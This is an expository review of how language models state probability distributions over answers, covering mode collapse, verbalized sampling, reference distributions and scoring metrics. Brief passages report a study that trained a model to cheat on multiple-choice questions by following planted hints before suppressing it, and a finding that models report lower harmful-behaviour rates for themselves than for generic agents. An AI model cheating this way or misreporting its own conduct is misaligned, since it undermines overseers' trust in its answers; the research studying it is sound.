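# Ground truth and scoring metrics for the response distributions language models state

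## What a stated response distribution is and what it can be checked against

A stated response distribution is a list of possible answers to a prompt, each with a probability, that a language model writes when a user asks for the range of answers instead of a single one. Some researchers call it a verbalised distribution. For the prompt "Name a US state", a model might write California 0.12, New York 0.10, and so on down to Wyoming. People use these lists to get more varied output, to estimate how a survey would turn out, and, more speculatively, to find out what a model could produce but normally doesn't. All of these uses assume that the probabilities match a reference distribution outside the list, and there is more than one candidate for that reference.

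A language model processes text as tokens, which *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) defines as elements of a fixed vocabulary, such as words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software samples a token (draws one according to those probabilities), adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For example, if "New" has probability 0.2 and "York" has probability 0.5 after "New", then "New York" has probability 0.1. Software usually works with the logarithms of the token probabilities, called token log-probabilities.

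A setting called temperature changes the probabilities used to draw each token. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, those probabilities stay the same at temperature 1, become 0.75 and 0.25 at temperature 2, and become about 0.99 and 0.01 at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token.

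Pretraining fits a model to a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text. Post-training then trains it to act as an assistant. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) follows these stages in Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers publish a copy of the model after each stage. Pretraining used about 6 trillion tokens. One line of post-training then used about 2.3 million demonstrations to imitate (supervised fine-tuning), about 200,000 pairs of preferred and dispreferred responses, and finally rewards on about 105,000 prompts. A model that has been through post-training is usually called an aligned model, regardless of its values.

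Aligned models repeat themselves. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models 96 questions with one-word answers, eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of all answers to "Name a tree", and "serendipity" made up 46% of answers to "Pick a word". Researchers call this concentration on one or a few answers mode collapse (the mode of a distribution is its most frequent value). *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compares Qwen3-14B before and after post-training. Ten samples per question fell into an average of 9.26 distinct groups before and 3.58 after. The paper grouped samples by overlap in wording, so part of the earlier variety may be the same answer in different words, but the drop is large.

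Raising the temperature sometimes can't make a model's samples match the distribution it states. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports cases in which GPT-4o's first choice was over a million times as probable as its second. A 70/30 split between the two would require a temperature near 17, but the interface allows at most 2.

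### Three ways to ask

Changing the question does more. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, tried "Name a US state" in three forms.

A direct prompt asks for one response. Across 500 responses to a direct prompt to name a US state, Claude 4 Sonnet answered California 95% of the time, Texas 4.8% and Ohio 0.2% (once). It never named the other 47 states.

A list prompt asks for several responses, or in this case all of them. Every state now appears, but the list has no weights. Counting each entry equally gives Wyoming the same share as California.

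A distribution prompt asks for responses and a probability for each. Averaged over ten runs, the stated probabilities had peaks and a long tail, and they fairly closely matched the frequency of the state names in RedPajama, a collection of about 900 million web documents. Zhang and colleagues named this third way of asking verbalized sampling, and others have adopted the name. *Verbalized Sampling* appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. Their ready-made prompt asks for five responses at a time, each with its text and a numerical probability, and can restrict them to probabilities below 0.10.

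Their explanation is that a collapsed model gives the most typical reply to any prompt, so it answers California when asked to name one state. When the prompt asks for a distribution over states, the most typical reply is a distribution, which they argue resembles what the base model learned in pretraining.

### The numbers are generated text

When a model writes "California: 0.12", it generates the digits token by token, just as it generates the word. The digits are likely text given the prompt and the model's training, and the model can produce them without retrieving the probability that it would answer California to the direct prompt. In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2026) call this second-order prediction because the output is a claim about probabilities. They prefer it to token log-probabilities for estimating the probabilities of real events, but note that whether the numbers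 follow even elementary rules, such as summing to one, must be checked externally.

The probabilities a model writes can differ widely from its internal ones. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to toss a coin that lands heads with probability 0.005. The model put a probability of 0.678 on the token for heads, although for most common kinds of distribution it could state the type and parameters correctly at least 90% of the time. In experiments by Jang and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly described a 70/30 split between two options, but when told to sample from it, chose the same option in all 200 calls.

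Both experiments put the target distribution in the prompt, so stating it correctly took little more than copying. They show that a model's stated distribution can differ from how it actually answers, but not where the stated numbers come from when the prompt supplies none, as with the US states.

### Four things a stated probability could be about

Zhang and colleagues asked for each state with "its corresponding probability relative to the full distribution". Their prompt doesn't define "the full distribution", and the phrase has at least four sensible readings. These can differ widely for a request such as "Name a tree".

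The number next to "oak" could mean the probability that this model would answer "oak" to the direct prompt. A researcher can check that by running the direct prompt many times and counting the answers, which gives the sampled distribution, or by reading the token log-probabilities. Some prompts make this meaning explicit. One in *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) poses an ethical dilemma and asks the model to predict the probabilities "that your future self will output after reasoning".

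Even when a prompt asks "what would you answer?", the response may describe something other than the model's own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured how often models behaved in certain ways, such as abandoning a correct answer under pushback, across nine evaluations, and asked the models to predict those rates. When models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves correlated with their behaviour at only +0.04. Asking the same question about capable AI agents in general gave a correlation of +0.16. Showing the exact test items raised the two figures to +0.24 and +0.28, respectively. On harmful behaviour, the rates that models gave for themselves were also 0.15 lower than those they gave for a generic agent. These are rates of conduct across situations, and a list of trees is much simpler, but the result is a good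 reason not to assume that a model asked what it would answer is describing itself.

A second reading is what the base model would answer. Verbalized sampling rests on this one: the stated distribution is supposed to bring back variety that post-training took away. The reference is then a set of samples from the base model, and it differs a lot from samples of the finished assistant. Parikh found that the base version of OLMo 3.1 32B gave the answer most popular among the 105 models 23% of the time, against 54% after supervised fine-tuning. (Part of that jump is just the model learning to answer a question at all.)

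The number could also describe what people answer. In the norms Parikh used, which came from American undergraduates around 2004, oak was the first tree that came to mind for 31% of people. People and models differ even more on countries, since 66% of those undergraduates named the United States and the models named it twice in 820 answers. *BehaviorBench* (2026) scores both a distribution the model states in a single reply and one built from many separate simulated answers against human data. The stated distribution tends to be closer to the human one.

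Finally, it could be about how often "oak" occurs in text. A word's frequency in a corpus differs from its frequency as a base model's answer to a question, though the two are easy to confuse because base models learn from text. The models' most common answer was also the candidate that occurs most often in text in only 14 of Parikh's 96 categories. Counts of a name also include other things with the same name. New York and Washington, which are also the names of cities, rank first and third in the RedPajama counts.

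| What the number could be about | Candidate reference | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| What this model would answer | Many runs of the direct prompt, or token log-probabilities | Depends on the exact prompt and settings; some providers hide log-probabilities |
| What its base model would answer | Samples from the base model | Needs access to the base model, which may continue the text without answering |
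| What people answer | Surveys and word-listing studies | Depends on which people, when, and how the question was put |
| How often the answer occurs in text | Counts in a large corpus | Counts mentions, whether or not they answer the question |

All four references need a rule for which responses count as the same outcome. For most purposes "Oak", "an oak tree" and "Oak!" are the same outcome, but whether "white oak" also belongs with them is a judgement call.

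In practice, API access limits which response distributions can be measured. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users report that GPT-5-series models return an error message that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models", though GPT-5.1 still returned some. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists temperature among the settings that model ignores, and Parikh found that 47 of the 105 models, as served, ignored a request for temperature 0. For models that ignore temperature, "what this model would answer" means what it answers at the provider's chosen settings.

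*Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) uses the same format for another purpose, which is easy to confuse with these. It has models list several answers to a factual question with scores that sum to one, where each score is the model's confidence that the answer is correct. A model could be 95% confident that Canberra is the capital of Australia and still expect many people to say Sydney. Such confidence scores aren't useful for a prompt like "Name a tree", which has hundreds of correct answers.

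### Two distances

Two measures appear in most of the results. The total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, from 0 for identical ones to 1 for no overlap. The KL divergence is the average log ratio of the first distribution's probabilities to the second's, weighted by the first. Suppose people choose A 70% of the time and B 30%, and a model states 50% for each. The TV is (0.2 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.2. The KL divergence from people to model is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.5), or about 0.08. If the model instead states 100% for A, the TV rises only to 0.3, but the KL divergence becomes infinite because the model gives zero probability to B, which people sometimes choose.

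On the US states, Zhang and colleagues report a KL of 0.12 between the text counts and Claude's stated distribution, 0.44 for the flat list and 16.16 for direct answers. (With 47 states missing, the last figure can only be finite if some small number stands in for the zeros, so its exact size means little.)

The same stated distribution can describe people plausibly but models very poorly. For example, a distribution that gives oak exactly 31% matches the undergraduates on oak, but its TV from the pooled answers of Parikh's 105 models is at least 0.64, because the two differ by that much on oak alone.

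### Two kinds of suppressed behaviour

Suppressed behaviour is behaviour that post-training made rarer but that the model may still be able to produce.

Training can reduce variety among equally good responses. For example, "beech" stopped coming up as the name of a tree, although nobody had penalised it. Zhang and colleagues attribute this kind of loss to raters' preference for familiar text. But some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues separated the two kinds by measuring the spread in meaning among all 16 responses to a prompt and then among only the correct ones. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the loss remained when they counted only correct responses. On a set of short programming problems, 38% remained, so most of the loss there came from the removal of wrong code, which was the purpose of the training. Over all 15 of their tasks, the two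 fully post-trained Olmo models kept 38% and 34% of the base model's variety.

In the other kind, training penalises a behaviour because somebody doesn't want it. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, first trained a model to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint towards a wrong option. The hint then flipped 70% of the answers that the model got right without it. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of honest reasoning in the presence of a hint reduced this to 6%. Further training can bring the cheating back, and how easily it returns varies with the model and the method of suppression. Because the researchers trained the model to cheat, this is a cleaner case than those that arise in ordinary post-training, although the rate was already 26% before they started.

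*The Alignment Veto* (2025) examines cultural questions that models decline to answer, and estimates the distribution each model was about to express when it refused. For 19 of 23 aligned models, that distribution was closer to human data than the answers the same model gave freely. Some of the gap may arise because the refused questions differ from the answered ones.

A distribution prompt affects the two kinds differently. It restores variety in the states and trees that models name, but barely changes how often they refuse harmful requests. On 353 such requests, Zhang and colleagues found that models refused 98.2% of the time with a direct prompt and 97.5% with a distribution prompt. When the request was for the quickest way to start a forest fire in a Californian redwood forest, the distribution prompt produced varied refusals.

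## Base-model samples and training-text frequencies as the reference

Zhang and colleagues blame mode collapse on raters' taste for familiar text. If that taste only exaggerates whatever was already likely in the base model, the base distribution survives in a distorted form, and it makes sense to check whether a stated distribution recovers it.

### How preference training could sharpen the base distribution

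Preference training uses a reward, which is a number for each response that developers fit to raters' choices. Zhang and colleagues split the reward into two parts:

reward(y) = u(y) + α log b(y)

Here y is a response, u(y) is how good it really is for the task, and b(y) is its probability under the base model, which serves as a measure of how typical the text is. The weight α measures how much raters favour typical text.

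Training then looks for the distribution p with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty is β times the KL divergence from p to b. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof of where this leads. At the best p, moving a little probability from one response to another can't improve the total, which requires reward(y) − β log(p(y)/b(y)) to have the same value for every response. Rearranging gives

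p(y) ∝ b(y) × exp(reward(y)/β)

where ∝ means that the right-hand side still needs rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. The typicality part of the reward contributes exp(α log b(y)/β), which is just b(y) to the power α/β. So

p(y) ∝ b(y)^γ × exp(u(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1. Raising probabilities to a power above 1 and rescaling them to sum to 1 makes the large ones larger and the small ones smaller. Suppose the base model gives three equally good jokes probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and γ is 5. The fifth powers are 0.03125, 0.00243 and 0.00032, which rescale to about 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01.

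Because the jokes are equally good, the factor exp(u(y)/β) is the same for all three and cancels. Taking fifth roots and rescaling therefore gives back 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. This is the same as sampling at temperature 5, if the temperature applied to whole responses instead of single tokens. In principle, then, the original relative probabilities of equally rewarded responses can be recovered after sharpening.

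Taking fifth roots doesn't fully restore the original probabilities if training also penalises one of the responses. Suppose raters found the third joke offensive, and the penalty multiplies its weight by exp(−4), or about 0.018. Its probability after training is then about 0.0002. Taking fifth roots gives 0.56, 0.34 and 0.10, so the offensive joke recovers only half of its original share. With a penalty of exp(−20), it would recover to only about 0.005. Restoring the full 0.20 requires knowing the size of the penalty, which can't be inferred from p alone, because a response can be rare after training either because the base model seldom produced it or because raters disliked it. The theory gives a reason to expect forgotten trees and states to return, but not behaviour that somebody deliberately trained away.

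### How strong is the bias?

To test whether raters favour typical text, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a set of responses that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more probable response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The fitted α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base as the measure of typicality and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of 0.07. Increasing the difference in typicality from one standard deviation below average to one above raised a response's chance of getting the higher rating by 17 to 19 percentage points.

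On four further datasets, the preferred response was also the more probable one between 52% and 62% of the time, depending on the dataset and the base model. (GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one of the four, so that one is about a model's taste.)

This is decent evidence that the bias exists, but it doesn't establish how much sharpening to expect, because the fit used the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. The two are the same for a one-token answer, so an α of 0.57 with β at 0.14 gives a γ of about 5. For a 100-token response, the bias is a hundredth as strong per unit of whole-response log-probability, so γ is about 1.04, which means almost no sharpening.

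Equally correct responses can also differ in quality. A clear response may be both more probable and more helpful than a muddled one, in which case part of α reflects the raters' good judgement.

### From a sharpened model to a stated list

The formula describes single responses. To extend it to stated distributions, Zhang and colleagues assume complete collapse, meaning that the aligned model always gives the same reply to the same prompt. A prompt for a list of jokes then always produces the same list, and picking from it at random gives each joke an equal chance. If the list includes probabilities, a person can pick according to those instead.

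Those numbers could take any values, including the base model's probabilities. The proof sets them equal to those probabilities and shows that sampling from the list then reproduces the base distribution. This format can therefore represent the base distribution, which an unweighted list can't, but the proof doesn't show that a model will write the right numbers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume an accurate model, and add that if each number is off by at most some amount, the resulting distribution is off by at most that amount too.

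The most probable table of jokes and probabilities does not obviously have to contain the base model's own probabilities for the original request, because the table is a reply to a different prompt. Experiments are needed to find out whether the two sets of probabilities agree.

### The US-state test

In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet the task "Name a US state". The reference was each state's share of all mentions of state names in RedPajama. They averaged ten plain lists and ten stated distributions. They ran the direct prompt 500 times to match the 500 names in ten lists of 50 states.

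All runs used temperature 0.7, which somewhat exaggerates the collapse of the direct answers. Claude's 95% for California would be roughly 89% at temperature 1, if one treats the other states as a single alternative.

The KL divergences were as follows.

| Model | Compared with | Direct answers | Plain list | Stated distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | RedPajama counts | 14.886 | 0.438 | 0.132 |
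| GPT-4.1 | Uniform distribution | 0.514 | 0.000 | 0.352 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | RedPajama counts | 16.160 | 0.438 | 0.122 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Uniform distribution | 0.892 | 0.000 | 0.412 |

Both models get the same list score, 0.438, because a list that names every state once is a uniform distribution. This score is a useful baseline because a model can get it by knowing the states' names and nothing about their frequencies. Stating probabilities reduces the score by 70% for GPT-4.1 and 72% for Claude. The direct scores are much less informative because of the unnamed states. Claude's 0.892, for instance, matches a comparison with only the three states it named.

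So the stated numbers carry information about which states come up more often, but it's less clear where that information comes from. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training text, so RedPajama is a stand-in for both. A model could also do fairly well by stating each state's share of the US population, which peaks at California and Texas and has a long tail ending in Wyoming. Zhang and colleagues don't report a comparison with population. Washington would be a good state to check, because it is third in the RedPajama counts but only 13th in population.

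The researchers describe the experiment as a proof of concept on a simple task. In a larger test of 40 questions of the same kind, they generated 100 answers per question with each method and compared the frequencies of those answers, rather than the stated probabilities, with RedPajama. The average KL divergence was 14.43 for direct prompts, 4.27 for list prompts and 3.50 for distribution prompts, so most of the improvement came from asking for many answers at once. Neither test shows how good the stated probabilities are for anything other than US states.

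### Counting mentions

Names shared with people, governments and countries, as well as cities, inflate the RedPajama counts. Washington's count also includes mentions of the president and the federal government. Georgia, which ranks seventh, shares its name with a country. Kansas ranks 18th, ahead of Maryland and Tennessee, which each have more than twice as many people. Mentions of Kansas City, most of which is in Missouri, presumably raise its count.

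Mistakes like these can change the score substantially. If the counts gave Washington 7% and a model stated 3%, that state would add 0.07 × ln(0.07/0.03), or about 0.06, to the KL, which is half of Claude's total. But the model might well be right about how often people answer "Washington" when asked for a state, and a model that matched the 7% would be reproducing a counting error.

Even if we separated the states from the cities, we would still be counting mentions rather than answers. "She moved to Texas in 2009" adds one to the count for Texas, although nobody had asked the writer to name a state. The problem is worse for "Name a tree", because most uses of "plane" have nothing to do with trees. A base model's probability for an answer depends on the whole prompt, so it is closer to an estimate of how often that answer would follow that question. The question may hardly ever occur in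 the training text, so there is nothing to count directly and the model has to generalise from similar passages.

Claude's direct answers also fit poorly with the counts. If preference training only sharpened the base distribution, an aligned model would settle on the base model's most common answer. Claude settled on California, but the most common state in RedPajama is New York. Either the counts don't reflect how Claude's base model would answer, or something besides sharpening led Claude to favour California.

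Jacobs and Grobol (2026) measured the gap between counts and predictions more directly in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*. They took the words people had used to complete 3,085 unfinished sentences, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a", and compared rankings from Pythia, a family of small base models, with rankings based on counts in Wikipedia. The models' rankings had a correlation of only 0.187 with a word's overall frequency, but 0.483 with a score based on how often the word follows the few words before it.

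Part of the gap arises because Pythia was trained on a broader collection of text than Wikipedia. But the correlation with the context-based counts also fell as the models grew, from 0.57 at 70 million parameters to 0.44 at 2.8 billion. If that trend continues, word counts are an even poorer guide to the base versions of current models, which are far larger.

### Asking a base model a question

Sampling the base model avoids the counting problems, but a researcher has to choose a prompt. Given only "Name a US state", a base model might continue with "that borders Canada" and then write more quiz questions instead of naming a state.

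The share of a base model's probability that goes to possible answers can depend heavily on how the prompt ends. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) compares 120 base models with their aligned versions on decision tasks. The base models put about 90% of their probability on tokens that stood for one of the decisions when the prompt ended in structured data for the model to complete, but less than 10% when it had a plainer ending. A researcher can discard everything that isn't an answer and rescale the rest, but with the plainer ending, the reference distribution then rests on less than a tenth of the model's original probability.

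The usual remedy is a few-shot prompt, which puts several worked examples before the real question. The examples get the base model to answer, but they also influence its answer. If the real question asks for a state, an obvious one is a more natural continuation after "Name a fruit: apple" and "Name a colour: blue" than it would be if the example answers were "quince" and "mauve".

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, found that the diversity of a base model's responses depends on the prompt. They sampled five responses per question from Llama 2 7B and measured how much the vocabulary of the responses overlapped, with more overlap meaning less variety. On 50 open-ended questions, the overlap was 0.11 for the base model with a bare prompt, 0.24 for the base model with a few-shot prompt and 0.34 for the aligned version. The change of prompt therefore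 accounted for more than half of the apparent effect of alignment. On 434 questions about controversial topics, the corresponding figures were 0.17, 0.23 and 0.36, so the change of prompt accounted for about a third.

### The 66.8% result

Zhang and colleagues report that verbalized sampling recovers 66.8% of the base model's diversity when the task is to write a poem that starts with a given line. They measured this on Tulu 3, an open family of models built on Llama 3.1 70B, whose developers published a copy after each stage of post-training. To score diversity, the researchers converted each poem to an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), averaged the similarity between pairs of poems and subtracted the result from 1.

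The base model scored 45.4%. With direct prompts, the score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and then to 10.8% after preference training. With distribution prompts, it stayed at around 30% throughout. After preference training, the model retained 66.8% of the base model's score with distribution prompts and 23.8% with direct prompts.

"Recovers" slightly overstates the result. Post-training removed 34.6 points of diversity under direct prompting, and the distribution prompt restored about 19.5 of them, or 56%. The base model's 45.4% is also an uncertain reference, because incoherent or off-topic poems would raise it, and sampling at temperature 0.7, which the researchers report using in all their experiments, would lower it.

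More importantly, the score only measures how much the poems differ from one another. A model could match the base model's 45.4% with poems that the base model would almost never write. The score also doesn't use the stated probabilities. The experiment is good evidence that asking for a distribution restores variety, but it doesn't test whether the poems follow the base model's distribution.

The theory that motivated the experiment also can't fully explain the Tulu scores. Of the 34.6 points lost under direct prompting, 24.6 were lost by the end of supervised fine-tuning. Typicality bias in preference pairs can't explain that part of the loss, because the model hadn't yet trained on any.

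Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, attribute mode collapse to the demonstrations used in supervised fine-tuning, which cover a narrower range of content than pretraining text. They had Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models write stories beginning "Once upon a time" and used another model to label features such as the setting, the genre and the main character's name. Models that fitted the demonstrations more closely told less varied stories, and adding more demonstrations reduced variety further. Asking an aligned model for several different stories at once increased variety, but the stories were still substantially less varied than the base model's.

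If training instead pulls a model towards the content of its demonstrations, the result isn't the base distribution raised to some power, so changing the temperature would not recover the base distribution. A stated distribution might still resemble the base model's, but the sharpening formula would no longer be a reason to expect that.

As a third explanation, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen et al., 2026) argues that the training objective itself causes a loss of diversity by construction, whichever algorithm optimises it. The formula above shows how this can happen even if raters have no typicality bias. With α at 0 and β at 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.3 multiplies one joke's probability relative to another's by exp(3), or about 20. The base model's proportions therefore survive only among jokes whose rewards are almost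 exactly equal.

### Is the base model worth matching?

Some of what base models produce is junk, such as a block of computer data that Lake and colleagues found among their Llama 2 samples. They had GPT-4 rate how helpful the base model's responses to the controversial questions were, and the average was 2.21 out of 5 with a bare prompt and 4.00 with a few-shot prompt. They also had GPT-4 check whether the aligned model's response covered what each base response contained. Base responses that added something new tended to be unhelpful, and Lake and colleagues concluded that quality control and merging several answers into one explained most of the lost diversity.

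On yes-or-no questions, the base model mostly answered either yes or no, while the aligned model more often presented both sides. An aligned model that states a high probability for a two-sided answer would therefore score badly against base samples, even if readers prefer that answer.

Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Karouzos and colleagues' newer results on Olmo 3 are less reassuring because some of the variety that post-training removed was among correct responses. Still, anyone who uses base samples as ground truth has to decide whether to filter them for quality first, and filtering changes the reference.

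The calibration of base models is also a good argument for using their samples as the reference. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) gave models a question after five worked examples, sampled 50 answers at temperature 1 and grouped answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They treated the largest group's share of the samples as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models they tested were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning first. When the largest group had 70% of the samples, for example, its answer was right about 70% of the time. This held for models from 0.5 billion to over 70 billion parameters, on both trivia and mathematics. Aligned models were often overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, the version with preference training was clearly worse calibrated than both the base model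 and a version with only supervised fine-tuning.

Their explanation is that pretraining rewards calibration. If a base model gave 70% to answers that were right only 60% of the time, lowering that figure would make it better at predicting text, and pretraining is likely to produce such an easy improvement. This requires the model to have, before it writes the first word, some internal estimate of how its answers will be distributed. A model that reasons step by step can't yet tell which answer it will reach, and base models did lose their calibration on mathematics problems when they reasoned first.

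On factual questions, the base model's frequencies contain useful information that preference training can damage, which is a reason to recover them. This argument doesn't apply to "Name a tree", because no frequency of "oak" is correct, so calibration can't show that the base model's frequency is better than the aligned model's.

Recent base models may already lean towards the answers assistants give most often, because web text collected after 2022 includes many chatbot replies and some developers mix questions and model answers into the later part of pretraining. An aligned model could then match its base model more easily, and the match would be weaker evidence that it had recovered anything lost in alignment.

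Base models are also not neutral random generators. When Jang and colleagues told three of them to draw from two uneven distributions over five options, all three missed both targets, by a total variation distance of 0.30 to 0.37, though the aligned versions were worse on average. These misses aren't errors if the reference is meant to be the base model's own tendencies, but they matter if base samples stand in for something else, such as the distribution that a prompt specifies or the answers that people would give.

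### The missing comparison

The most direct test would score the probabilities an aligned model states against samples from its own base model, but no published study appears to have done this. Zhang and colleagues couldn't do it for the US states because the base versions of GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet aren't public. Access isn't the obstacle for open models, since the 120 pairs in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* can all be downloaded.

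The closest work from 2026 uses other references. Jang and colleagues had three base models and their aligned versions available, but their references were human data or targets given in the prompt, as were those of Arabi and colleagues and *BehaviorBench*. Springer and colleagues compared aligned models with their own base models, but they measured variety and didn't ask the models for probabilities.

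Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small add-on for several Qwen2.5 base models so that, given a school mathematics problem, the model would immediately output the distribution of its own sampled answers. Models that learned to do this more accurately were also better calibrated. This method scores a written distribution against real base-model samples, but the models needed training to produce it and were describing their own current answers. In verbalized sampling, an aligned model must instead state the distribution of an earlier version of itself, without training for the task.

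A proper test would also need more than one base-model reference distribution. Suppose two reasonable few-shot prompts produce base distributions with a total variation distance of 0.2 between them. A stated distribution within 0.2 of either one is about as close to it as the two base distributions are to each other.

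## Token log-probabilities as the reference

A researcher who can see the token probabilities of a base or aligned model can read an answer distribution from them without sampling. This is the most precise reference for checking a stated distribution against what the same model would answer, but it works well only when the answers are short, the researcher has listed the ways of writing them, and the model answers immediately.

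### Reading a distribution from tokens

In *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient* (Lin, 2026), eleven open models read interview transcripts and rated eight symptoms of depression from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). Lin started each reply with "Answer:" so that the next token should be the rating. For each option, the software added the probabilities of the versions with and without a leading space, which are different tokens. It then divided each sum by the total for all the options, so that the results summed to one. Lin also kept that total, because a low total means that the model was likely to write something other than a rating.

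*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) adds up the probabilities of four spellings of each answer, such as "red" and "Red", each with and without a space. This misses other ways of continuing the sentence, as the paper acknowledges, but the aligned models it tested put almost all their probability on the listed words.

When a model doesn't do that, the missing wordings can change the result. Suppose a model has to report how a coin landed, and its possible replies have these probabilities:

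| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| heads | 0.20 |
| Heads | 0.05 |
| tails | 0.28 |
| Tails | 0.02 |
| The coin landed on heads | 0.30 |
| The coin landed on tails | 0.05 |
| Anything else | 0.10 |

If a researcher counts only the lower-case words, the probability of heads is 0.20/0.48, or 42%. Adding the capitalised words raises it to 0.25/0.55, or 45%. Adding the full sentences as well raises it to 0.55/0.90, or 61%, so the more probable answer changes from tails to heads.

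Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. Their example is "computer" and "PC", which split the probability of a single answer. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the split by subtracting the probability of each option's listed form from the total probability of all the ways of expressing that option, then summing over the options. With "heads" and "tails" as the listed forms, that gives (0.55 − 0.20) + (0.35 − 0.28) = 0.42. The paper also notes that unlisted strings can't change the top answer if their total probability is smaller than the gap between the top two options. Here the unlisted strings have a total probability of 0.52 and the gap is 0.08, so they could change the top answer.

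A similar bound covers the whole distribution. If the listed wordings have 99% of the probability, the total variation distance between the rescaled and complete distributions is at most 0.01, because only the remaining 1% can differ. The total that Lin kept therefore also bounds the reading's error.

Holtzman and colleagues proposed a correction that compares each option's probability after the question with its probability after a generic prompt for the same kind of task. This helps options that are rare in any context, and it makes sense for picking the right answer to a multiple-choice question. It would be a mistake for "Name a tree", because a generic prompt about trees makes "oak" likely for much the same reasons as the question does. The correction would therefore cancel most of the preference the researcher wants to measure.

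The alternative is to sum the probabilities of every string that means the same thing. That requires a rule for sorting strings into outcomes, and Wagner and Abend ask how such a rule should classify "probably heads".

### Answers of several tokens

Reading only the first token merges answers that begin with the same token. Four US states begin with "New", so to distinguish New York from New Mexico, a researcher has to multiply the probability of "New" by the probability of the token that follows.

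The researcher also needs a rule for where an answer ends. Lin had the models rate each patient's total score directly, from 0 to 24, so a "1" could be the whole answer or the start of a number from 10 to 19. Suppose a model writes numbers digit by digit, gives "1" a probability of 0.5, and follows it with another digit 80% of the time. The answer 1 then has a probability of 0.1, and the numbers from 10 to 19 share the other 0.4. Lin's intended rule multiplies each number's probability by the chance that the next token isn't a digit. The code applied this factor to only some of the numbers, but when Lin re-scored 25 participants with the full rule, no average total changed by more than 0.008 points.

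It is harder to tell where an answer ends when it is written in words. "Washington" may be the whole answer or the start of "Washington, D.C.", and a complete answer can be followed by a full stop, a new line or an explanation. A researcher has to decide which of these mark the end of the answer.

### Option letters

Multiple-choice questions avoid both problems by making every answer a single letter, but the choice of letters affects the answer. Lin ran the depression ratings with A meaning "not at all" and again with A meaning "nearly every day". Reversing the letters alone changed the share of people whom a model flagged as depressed by a median of 21 percentage points, and by as much as 85. Digits worked better than letters in either order. With digits, the typical configuration ranked a person who had screened positive for depression above one who hadn't 78% of the time, compared with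 71% for letters and 66% for reversed letters.

An example answer in the prompt can have an even larger effect. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave six aligned models 414 opinion questions from American surveys. One version of the prompt illustrated the format with a dummy question that ended in "Answer: C". With that prompt, C was Llama 2 70B's most probable letter on about 85% of the questions, compared with 32% when the prompt just told the model to start with a letter.

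Shuffling the options and averaging the results, as Wang and colleagues did, reduces the effect of position. But the average describes a mixture of prompts, so we may have no reason to expect it to match a distribution that a model stated in response to one fixed order.

### When the first token disagrees with the answer

An aligned model may begin with "Sure" or restate the question before answering. The answer letters then have tiny probabilities at the first position, and rescaling those probabilities makes them look like a real preference.

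Wang and colleagues compared the most probable letter at the first position with the option the model chose in its full reply. The two disagreed on 66.2% of the opinion questions for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version. On a general knowledge test, the smaller model scored 41.0% by its written answers and 34.9% by its first tokens. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were also more robust when researchers altered the questions or options, except for a Mistral model whose first tokens already matched its text.

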